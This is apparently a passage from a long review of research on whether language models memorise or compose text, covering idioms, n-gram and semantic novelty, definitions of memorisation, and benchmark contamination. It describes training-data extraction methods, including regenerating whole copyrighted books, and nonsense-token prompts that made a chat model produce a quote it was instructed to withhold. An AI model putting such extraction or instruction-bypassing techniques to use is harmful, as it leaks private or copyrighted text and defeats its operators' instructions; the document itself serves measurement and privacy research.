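Idioms should need memory most, because nobody could work out from the English words that the Dutch equivalent of "what goes around comes around" is a saying about passing a ball. In the University of Edinburgh thesis *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, Dankers (2025) tested this with models that translate English into five other languages. Dankers compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence's reference translation when the pair was in its training data with the probability it assigned when the pair was not.

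Sentences with proverbs, idioms or figurative compounds such as "sitting duck" scored lower on both measures than other sentences of the same length. Dankers concludes that the models memorise formulaic phrases less, probably because their translations are often paraphrases with few words that correspond to the original. That conclusion depends on the measure, because the difference between the two scores, which shows how much a model gained from seeing the sentence, was no lower for idioms and proverbs than for the control sentences, and was higher for figurative compounds. These sentences were hard for the models whether or not they had seen them. Dankers calls the experiments exploratory, but the thesis reports more generally that translation models often render idioms word for word.

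A model that translates an idiom correctly seems to treat it somewhat like a unit. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024), a survey, describes work by Dankers and colleagues in which the words of an idiom exchanged more information with each other, and less with the rest of the sentence, when the context was figurative. The grouping was fragile, since removing some information from the representations brought back the literal translation. The survey finds that models capture the meaning of phrases inconsistently. In one experiment, models' similarity scores for pairs of phrases agreed much less with people's ratings when the two phrases had the same words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law". Most of the models in the survey are much older and smaller than today's, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

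### Retrieved or computed?

Houghton and colleagues reason that if a model composed "pick up" from its parts, its representation of "up" would be the same in every phrase. This is too strict, because a model adjusts every word to its context, even in new sentences, and in their own later figures context accounts for most of the variation in a token. A distinct "up" in "pick up" could therefore result from a general rule for combining verbs with particles. They reply that a general effect of verbs would lower the score equally for all phrases, whereas the score falls gradually as phrases become more frequent. This shows that experience with a phrase matters, but more experience could also make a model better at computing the phrase from its parts, and the probe cannot distinguish this from retrieval.

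Stored phrases are harder to distinguish from composed ones in a model than in a person. The models in these studies have no separate list of phrases to look up. They calculate the representation of "pick up" afresh each time, using the same network that handles new combinations. Houghton and colleagues accept this and suggest that stored items and productive rules may be two ends of one continuum. On that view, saying that a model stores a phrase means roughly that training has adjusted the network to that particular phrase, beyond what it learned about the words in general.

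Storing phrases whole would fit with *construction grammar*, a linguistic theory that treats words, idioms and sentence patterns all as stored pairings of form and meaning (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025, *Dancing with Deer*). A speaker who knows the fixed phrase "let alone", for instance, also knows what kinds of expression can go on either side of it. Bonial and colleagues also found that models could extend the meaning of a new expression after a single exposure, so phrase-level meaning does not always depend on many repetitions.

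An intervention that damaged a model's use of "pick up" but left it able to use "pick" and "up" in unfamiliar combinations would be better evidence that it retrieves the phrase whole. The experiments on attention heads come closest, but they separate tokens from meanings rather than familiar phrases from new ones. Even a clear result would be little evidence about reasoning, because a model solving the base-eight version of the bat-and-ball problem could retrieve "the ball costs" as a single unit and still have to work out that the price is four cents.

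## How much model output repeats training text?

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search it for every string the model writes. How much repetition they find depends heavily on how long a string must be to count as a match.

### Counting unseen strings

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and *n-novelty* is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur anywhere in the training corpus:

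n-novelty = (n-grams in the text that the corpus lacks) / (all n-grams in the text)

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with letters instead of words. Its example checks the text "lloyd" against a corpus of two documents, "hello" and "world".

| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Missing from the corpus | n-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
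| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 = 50% |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 = 100% |

A figure for n-novelty means little without the value of n. Almost all the individual words in a model's output appear in its training text, but almost none of the 100-word strings do. Novelty never falls as n grows, because any string that contains a new string is itself new.

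The *non-novel suffix length* does not depend on choosing n. For each token in the output, it is the length of the longest string ending at that token that also appears in the corpus. If the corpus is "hello world" and each letter is a token, the lengths for the output "lloyd" are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The "y" scores 0 because it is not in the corpus. The mean is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The maximum is useful because one very long copy hardly changes the mean.

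Merrill and Elazar used the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens, which would take far too long to search string by string. Their program, Rusty-DAWG, adapts an index that biologists use for genomes. It reads the text being checked one token at a time and tracks the longest match so far, so the search takes no longer in a large corpus than in a small one. The index is large, however, at about 29 bytes per corpus token.

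### Why the comparison needs new human text

Ordinary English sentences often match text in a large corpus by coincidence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 826 of them word for word in the six trillion tokens used to train the model OLMo 3 32B. The corpus may include the volunteers' own website, but people also write the same short sentences independently.

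Even a model's mistakes may be copied from its training text. Researchers who study children have taken forms such as "becomed" as evidence that a child is applying a rule, since the child has presumably never heard them. But McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found the incorrect regular past tense of all 92 basic irregular English verbs in the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

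A model's n-novelty has to be compared with that of human text written after the training corpus was collected. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's validation set, which its makers had held back from training. A quarter of the documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full, evidently because the web contains many copies of the same pages. They switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

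McCoy and colleagues made the first large comparison using a set of tests called RAVEN, which they applied to GPT-2 and three smaller models. In the output of the smaller models, which were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, only 2% to 3% of two-word strings were new, compared with 6% in human text. For three-word strings, the figures were 17% to 22%, compared with 31%. Strings longer than six words were new more often in the models' output than in human text.

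In exceptional cases, GPT-2 copied passages of over 1,000 words from its training text. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models copy long passages that they have seen many times. The Wikipedia corpus has 159 articles about the Boat Race, a yearly rowing contest, which share many sentences. All three small models reproduced the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the corpus.

Merrill and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Pythia-12B, a much larger model trained on the Pile. About 8% of its two-token strings were new, compared with 5% in human text, but only 93% of its 10-token strings were new, compared with 98% in human text. Human text had a higher share of new strings at every length above four tokens.

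Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the disagreement, but differences in method probably contributed. McCoy's human text came from the models' test sets, which may have overlapped with the training text, as the Pile's test set did. Such overlap would make human text look less novel in long strings. Each word from McCoy's models was also sampled from the 40 most likely, whereas Pythia's output was sampled from all tokens. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's sampling, its output, like that of McCoy's models, was less novel than human text in short strings.

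### Model size and the choice of words

Larger models repeat more. The mean suffix length rose from about 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 6.2 in the largest (12 billion). New human text averaged 4.7, so the smallest models repeated less than people did. The smallest models also write worse English, which can produce strings that nobody has written before.

The way a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities affects repetition more than the model's size does. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At the normal setting, 93% of Pythia-12B's 10-token strings were new. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced this to 71%, and always picking the most likely token reduced it to 69%. When the program searched for the most probable text overall, tracking eight candidates at once, one document included 408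 consecutive tokens from the Pile, the model's training data.

Much of the long repetition is boilerplate. Pythia-12B reproduced 64 tokens from the start of a standard software licence, a passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Barmina and colleagues found similar text in the output of three newer models, including OLMo 3 32B. A standard way to try to extract memorised text is to prompt a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document. The models usually repeated about as much with no prompt, or with only a common word such as "The", as they did with this method.

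The models repeated much less when continuing an ordinary sentence. The longest match in each output then averaged 13 to 18 tokens, and at most 3 outputs in 10,000 consisted entirely of a training passage of 50 tokens or more. Merrill's main figures come from unprompted text, so they may overstate how much a model repeats in everyday use.

The shorter matches include many phrases that linguists would call formulaic. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) lists examples from Google's Gemini 1.5, such as "as the sun dipped below the horizon". A novelist could write the same words without copying them from any particular book.

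### Searching by meaning

Searches for identical strings miss reworded text, such as the racket-and-shuttlecock solution, and reworded code is a similar problem. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches for a model's output in its training data within seconds. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this tool on code with renamed variables and found it much worse than a less literal method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

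Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, search for similar meanings instead. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method has three stages:

1. *Retrieve.* They cut the whole training corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and compute an embedding for each. For every text the model writes, they find the 100 chunks with the closest embeddings.
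2. *Rerank.* They cut the model's text into pieces of a chosen length, from 50 to 500 tokens. A slower and more precise program compares each piece with the 100 candidates, and they keep the highest similarity.
3. *Calibrate.* They put human text that is not in the corpus through the same two stages, then divide the model's scores by the median human score.

The last stage is necessary because similarity scores also vary with a text's length and subject, even when the text is certainly new. If a model's passage scores 0.66 and the human median is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.1, so the passage is slightly closer to the corpus than human writing usually is. A calibrated score below 1 means the passage is more novel than human writing usually is.

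Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When given 1,000 tokens of human text to continue, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Text the models wrote without such a context was closer to the training data, though less so in longer passages. They also found similarities across much longer passages than word matching had.

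They then looked only at answers marked correct on three sets of tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than rewritten texts or answers to general questions, presumably because there are few sensible ways to write out a short calculation. Answers from the SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters were less novel than those from the version with 360 million, which agrees with the results for Pythia.

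The choice of human text affects the scores. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the reference answers for the general questions with other approved answers, the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models swapped places in the ranking. Most other comparisons held, and removing incoherent text from a small sample made little difference. The method is therefore better for showing broad differences between groups of texts than for judging a single answer.

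### Does post-training make text more novel?

In all three kinds of task, the SmolLM2 models trained to follow instructions produced more novel text than the base models. Davydov and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models to answer in more varied ways. However, they searched only the text from the first stage of training, so anything a model learned to say during post-training counted as new.

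Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that answers can look novel when they use a formula that developers teach to many models. In one of their examples, the larger base model was asked how many people are in its family and replied that it had no comment, with a calibrated score of 4.18. The instruction-tuned version began with the formula "I'm sorry, but as an AI" and scored 0.52, which counts as very novel.

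*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by searching the post-training data as well. The share of unseen five-word strings was still higher in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B than in the original model. It rose from 37% to 42% in story endings, from 52% to 56% in practical problem-solving, and from 41% to 71% in lines of poetry. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the poetry task closely resembled the instructions used in post-training.

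Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, found the opposite using their *Creativity Index*. They look for strings of at least L words that match existing text, then calculate the share of words outside those strings. For example, if each letter in "lloyd" stood for a word and only "llo" had a match, the share at L = 3 would be 2/5. The index adds up these shares over a range of values of L, so a text that could be assembled from long existing pieces gets a low score.

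Professional writers and famous speakers scored 66% higher than the models on average. Training on people's preferences between answers, a common form of post-training, lowered the models' scores by 30%. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the drop was only 9%. Post-training may therefore have pushed the models towards common wording more than towards common content.

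Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Lu's team searched a general collection of web pages instead of each model's own training data. A phrase can be common on the web but absent from a particular corpus, or the reverse. The tasks also differed, with Lu's models writing several paragraphs of a novel, poem or speech and Padmakumar's writing much shorter pieces. Both studies included OLMo, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The evidence does not settle whether post-training makes text more novel in general.

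### Repeated sentence patterns

Frames lie between exact wording and meaning. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, search for them by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become the same string: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A *syntactic template* is such a string that recurs often in a collection of texts.

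When nine models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one of the common six-word templates, compared with 38% of human-written summaries and reviews. The gap was much smaller for summaries of medical evidence (88% for the models and 83% for people) because people also write these to a formula.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for OLMo's templates among the most common patterns in a sample of its training text. They found 75% of the templates there, but only 34% of other patterns from the model's output. Some difference is expected because they chose the templates for being frequent, and patterns that are frequent in one collection of English are likely to be frequent in another. The model had also learned to predict the templates very early in training, so they did not come from post-training.

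Grammar is much less repetitive at the level of whole sentences. McCoy and colleagues found that 64% of GPT-2's sentences had a structure that matched no sentence in its training text, about the same as the 61% for people. A sentence can have a new overall structure and still consist of very common short patterns.

Frames also show up in recent models that do not copy the words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the phrase "rather than" in research papers, including papers that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and other models wrote from a real paper's title and abstract. In the GPT models' papers, no 13-word string around "rather than" also appeared in the original paper. This rules out copying long strings from that paper, but not from the rest of the training data, which is not public.

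Templates can also reveal copying with small changes. Given the start of a passage about industrial rents from its training data, OLMo-7B continued with the original sentences but changed the rents from $5.94 and $5.63 per square foot to $13.92 for both. A search for exact text would count the changed rents as new text. The share of passages that Shaib and colleagues classed as memorised rose from 5.3% to 6.4% when they included passages where only the parts of speech matched.

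### New words, old solutions

Nearly all these measurements need a public training corpus, and the developers of the most capable models do not release theirs. The largest model that any of these studies compared with its own corpus has 32 billion parameters, and many of the detailed results come from models with fewer than 13 billion. Larger Pythia and SmolLM2 models repeated more training text than smaller ones, but outside researchers cannot check whether this trend continues in the most capable models.

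A high novelty score is also weak evidence of original thought. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that about 91% of the most novel expressions by n-gram count did not strike expert writers as creative. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi asked people to rate 200 short stories, half of them written by models. The Creativity Index had almost no correlation (0.07) with people's ratings for creativity.

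Padmakumar and colleagues try to exclude novel nonsense by combining the share of unseen n-grams with a quality score, using the harmonic mean:

2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

A text with an originality of 0.8 and a quality of 0.2 gets a combined score of only 0.32, while a text with 0.5 for each gets 0.5. The quality scores come from another language model, though, and agreed only moderately well with human ratings.

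Filtering for correct answers can let through answers that contradict the benchmark's reference. SmolLM2's most novel published answer to a question about swallowing gum warned that it "can cause a blockage in your digestive system". The scoring program marked this as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum will pass through.

Short answers are also hard to assess by matching text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgements of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to its training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and 1% in its decisions. A decision of a few words has little room for a match, so the low figure doesn't show that the model reached its decisions itself. A model could recall a short answer such as "five cents" without repeating any long string.

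Finally, none of these measures tracks the steps of a solution. One of Davydov and colleagues' problems asks how long a car travelling at half of 60 miles an hour takes to cover 480 miles. The base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2 both divided 60 by 2, then 480 by 30, and got 16 hours, in nearly the same words. Yet the base model's answer scored 1.31, which counts as less novel than human writing, and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.73, which counts as more novel. If the training data contained a *semantic duplicate* of the problem (the same problem in other words), the instruction-tuned model could have recalled both steps and still been scored as more novel than human writing.

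## When has a model memorised a text?

When a model's output matches text in its training corpus, the model may have remembered the text or composed it afresh. Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of definition to distinguish these cases. Two texts can illustrate how the definitions disagree: a software licence that occurs thousands of times in the corpus, and a paragraph that occurs once, on an obscure web page.

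### Continuing a training passage

The most common definition is *extraction*. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data, always picking the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

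Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and counted a success only if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. Three things made extraction more likely:

- *Model size.* A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- *Repetition.* The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.
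- *Prompt length.* The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

These rates are high because the sample deliberately favoured repeated text. A model may also have memorised a text even when extraction fails, since a longer prompt might have worked.

To check whether larger models are just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

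### The chance of reproducing a text

A model that always picks the most likely token can fail to reproduce a text because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-12B. The model's most likely tokens matched the first 36 tokens of the true continuation, but the correct 37th token ranked second, and the output diverged from there. When tokens were sampled instead, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation.

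*Probabilistic extraction* uses this chance, p, as the measure. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn, so it is small unless nearly all of those probabilities are very high. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, p for 50 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The chance that one sample misses the text is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting the text at least once is therefore:

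1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01 and someone samples 100 times, the chance of getting the text at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 samples. Hayes and colleagues do not say how many samples should count, because a leaked credit card number matters more than a stock phrase.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted near copies in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by adding up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. With near copies included, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

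### Whole books

Averages like these can hide texts that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the book's next 50.

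Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, was the main exception. Only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection were extractable from it, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of *Harry Potter* but 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*.

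Cooper and colleagues then gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for the most probable continuation. The model regenerated almost all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They helped only by supplying a new chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

### Memorised or just predictable?

Like n-novelty, extraction rates mean little without a comparison with text the model has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages, while the rate expected for unseen passages was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be good guesses. For 50 tokens the figures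 were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one "unseen" passage that the model reproduced turned out to be in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore fairly good evidence of memorisation, unlike a 10-token match.

They compared each book with a newer one by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest probability the model assigned to any passage in the newer book as the threshold for memorisation. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was about 10⁻²¹, and passages above it covered 68.5% of the book. A single newer book is only a rough guide to how predictable the older one is, but with a threshold 100,000 times higher, passages above it still covered 55.6% of the book.

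A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ will never appear in practice, because even at a thousand samples a second, reaching a 95% chance of seeing it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling a text *extractably memorised* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

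### Training with and without the text

Another approach, which Dankers used for translations of idioms, is to ask what difference the text made to the model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

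Performance here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. If models trained with a paragraph get 80% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 50%, the paragraph's score is 0.3.

Retraining a model for every text would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a dataset. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300 or so. Among news articles, two reports on share options from the same template each had a memorisation score of about 0.04, while a report about a suspended school student scored 0.28. For documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), even though more copies make a text easier to extract.

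These models made 60 passes over their training data, so they processed a document 60 times even if it occurred in the data only once. A large model usually makes far fewer passes and would probably have much lower scores for such documents.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter definition called *contextual memorisation*. A model trained without a text may predict it best partway through training, then get worse as it starts to memorise other texts. They therefore count a text as memorised only when the model predicts it better than a model trained without it does at any point in training.

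One study compared the definitions by training the language model Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracking three strings of different frequency. Under a fixed accuracy threshold, like the one in an extraction test, the most frequent string counted as memorised first and the rarest last. The counterfactual and contextual definitions reversed this order, because the model could learn most of a frequent string's patterns from other strings.

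### A shorter prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, treat memorisation as compression. They divide the number of tokens in a text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If the ratio is above 1, they count the text as memorised, since the prompt is too short to have supplied it. Finding the shortest prompt is difficult, so a program adjusts random tokens until the model produces the text, then tries again with fewer.

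This test can find text that a model has been instructed to withhold. When told not to give famous quotes, Llama-2-7B-chat refused an ordinary request for one, but a few nonsense tokens still made it produce a quote about imperfection and beauty.

The test also has false positives. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt that produces a long text, but a model can work out that text without having memorised it. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such cases as a grey area. They found that text posted online after training generally did not compress. But Cooper and colleagues, in their study of first principles, found a prompt short enough to pass the test that made Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, produce a 2026 quote from the basketball player Jalen Brunson. Compression therefore needs the same comparison with unseen text as extraction does.

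### How much fits in a model

A fifth approach measures memorisation in bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. A text to which the model assigns probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits to encode without a model. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any saving from using the trained model must come from memory. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues take as the models' *capacity*.

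Ordinary text does have patterns, so they compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

In practice, "both" means whichever model predicts the text better. If a paragraph takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

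Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceeded a model's capacity to memorise, the model memorised less of each text and became better at predicting new ones. With enough data, the extraction rate for training text fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen text. They conclude that the remaining extractions came from general knowledge of language.

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token on average. A model can still recite *Harry Potter* because it need not divide its capacity evenly, and because famous books and quotations recur across real corpora, whereas Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates. If the estimate holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity is about 252 billion bits, enough for over 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby* as plain text. That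 is a large extrapolation, since the models used to measure capacity had at most 20 million parameters.

### The licence and the paragraph

The table gives the likely result of each definition for the two texts, assuming a large model trained on a large corpus.

| Definition | Licence, thousands of copies | Paragraph, one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Memorised | Usually not memorised |
| Probabilistic extraction | Memorised, with p close to 1 | Usually not, with p close to 0 |
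| Counterfactual | Score near 0 | Low score, but possibly higher than the licence's |
| Compression | Memorised | Usually not memorised |
| Bits beyond a reference model | Few, if the reference model also knows the licence | Few, or many if the corpus is small |

The definitions differ most on the licence. It is easy to extract, but leaving one copy out of the training data changes little because thousands of others remain. Cooper and colleagues found a similar case in their study of books when they extracted the copyright notice of a novel published after the model was trained. Much the same notice appeared in many books in the training data. The licence would probably also have a high counterfactual score if Zhang and colleagues' experiment removed every copy at once.

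The best definition of memorisation depends on the question. Someone worried that a corpus contains one person's medical history needs to know how that one document affected the model. A publisher who suspects copying cares more about whether the model reproduces the text, however many copies it was trained on.

### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Extraction also treats the licence in the same way as a list of consecutive numbers, which a model could continue without having seen it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort extracted passages into three classes with simple rules:

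- *Recitation* is the reproduction of a passage with at least six duplicates in the corpus, such as a software licence or a Bible verse.
- *Reconstruction* covers passages that repeat a few tokens or count upwards, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- *Recollection* is everything else, and would include the rare paragraph if a model reproduced it.

They applied the rules to every passage for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, had reproduced the next 32 exactly. Recitation accounted for most of these passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, while reconstruction's share barely changed.

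The rise in recollection suggests that larger models memorise more rare text, but the recollection class also includes much legal and religious text that differs only slightly from common versions, and code that follows patterns the two reconstruction rules miss. Some of these passages may really be recitation or reconstruction. The three classes are still useful, because a program that predicted which passages a model would memorise did better when it treated them separately.

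### Remembering a method

These definitions concern particular texts, so, like the measures of novelty, they cannot detect a remembered method or plan. If a model solves the election puzzle with steps learned from hundreds of puzzles like the bat and ball, there may be no training passage to extract, and removing any one of those puzzles from the training data would hardly change its performance. Morris and colleagues deliberately count such knowledge as generalisation, and give the example of a model that can work out 2¹⁰⁰.

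Zhang and colleagues come closest with *counterfactual influence*, which measures how much training on one text improves predictions of another. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly identical articles, though the team suspected that more capable models would also show influence between texts that share a meaning but not wording. Testing for a remembered method this way would require removing every text that teaches it from the training data, and for most methods nobody has a list of those texts.

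Inspecting the model's layers is not promising either, because Dankers found that memorisation was spread over many of them and intertwined with the ability to generalise.

Comparing performance on seen and unseen questions has the same limitation. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data of several models, then changed the training to reward confident predictions more strongly. Accuracy rose on the added questions but stayed about the same on the others, which suggests the models had learned answers rather than methods. If they had learned a reusable method, accuracy would have risen on both groups, and the comparison would have shown no sign of memorisation.

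## Did the model see the test in training?

Zhang and Emami knew which questions their models had seen because they had added those questions to the training data. With a commercial model, usually only the developer can check, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. How well this works depends on whether they have the training data, the probability the model gives each token, or only its answers.

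### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the corpus can look for n-grams that it shares with the test. Before training, developers do this to remove test items, a step called *decontamination*. GPT-3's developers searched for shared 13-grams, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) compares the methods disclosed for nine models or model families. Nearly all of them match strings. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mention filtering by meaning, and they give no details.

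String matching misses reworded items and can also raise false alarms. The reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so a filter flags any corpus that includes Wikipedia, even if the corpus doesn't contain the questions and answers.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, a term they use broadly. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of OLMo 3's training data, covering 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all the post-training data. For each test problem, they retrieved the closest passages and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

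Researchers found at least one duplicate in a training corpus for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the corpus contained that function in another programming language.

The judge wrongly accepted about 5% of the MBPP pairs that people had marked as unrelated. At that rate, nearly every problem would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. A second model therefore checked the accepted pairs. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the result.

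In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm, so the figures above do not mean that three-quarters of the CodeForces questions leaked. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the solver thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Among the four levels of reuse, this is a familiar method. Restatements and paraphrases in the same language made up only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs.

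Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced several published filters and measured what share of the duplicate pairs each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Low figures are partly expected because OLMo's developers had already filtered the data, so the search could find only what was left. But their filtering missed some exact copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles the developers used to report OLMo 3's progress, appeared word for word in the post-training data. They have since corrected this.

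### Using the model's probabilities

Without the corpus, researchers can try *membership inference*, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A well-known method is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. The method therefore uses only the least likely tokens:

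Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence uses only its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is the average of −4.6 and −3.2, or −3.9. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4, and it is more likely that the model saw the sentence in training.

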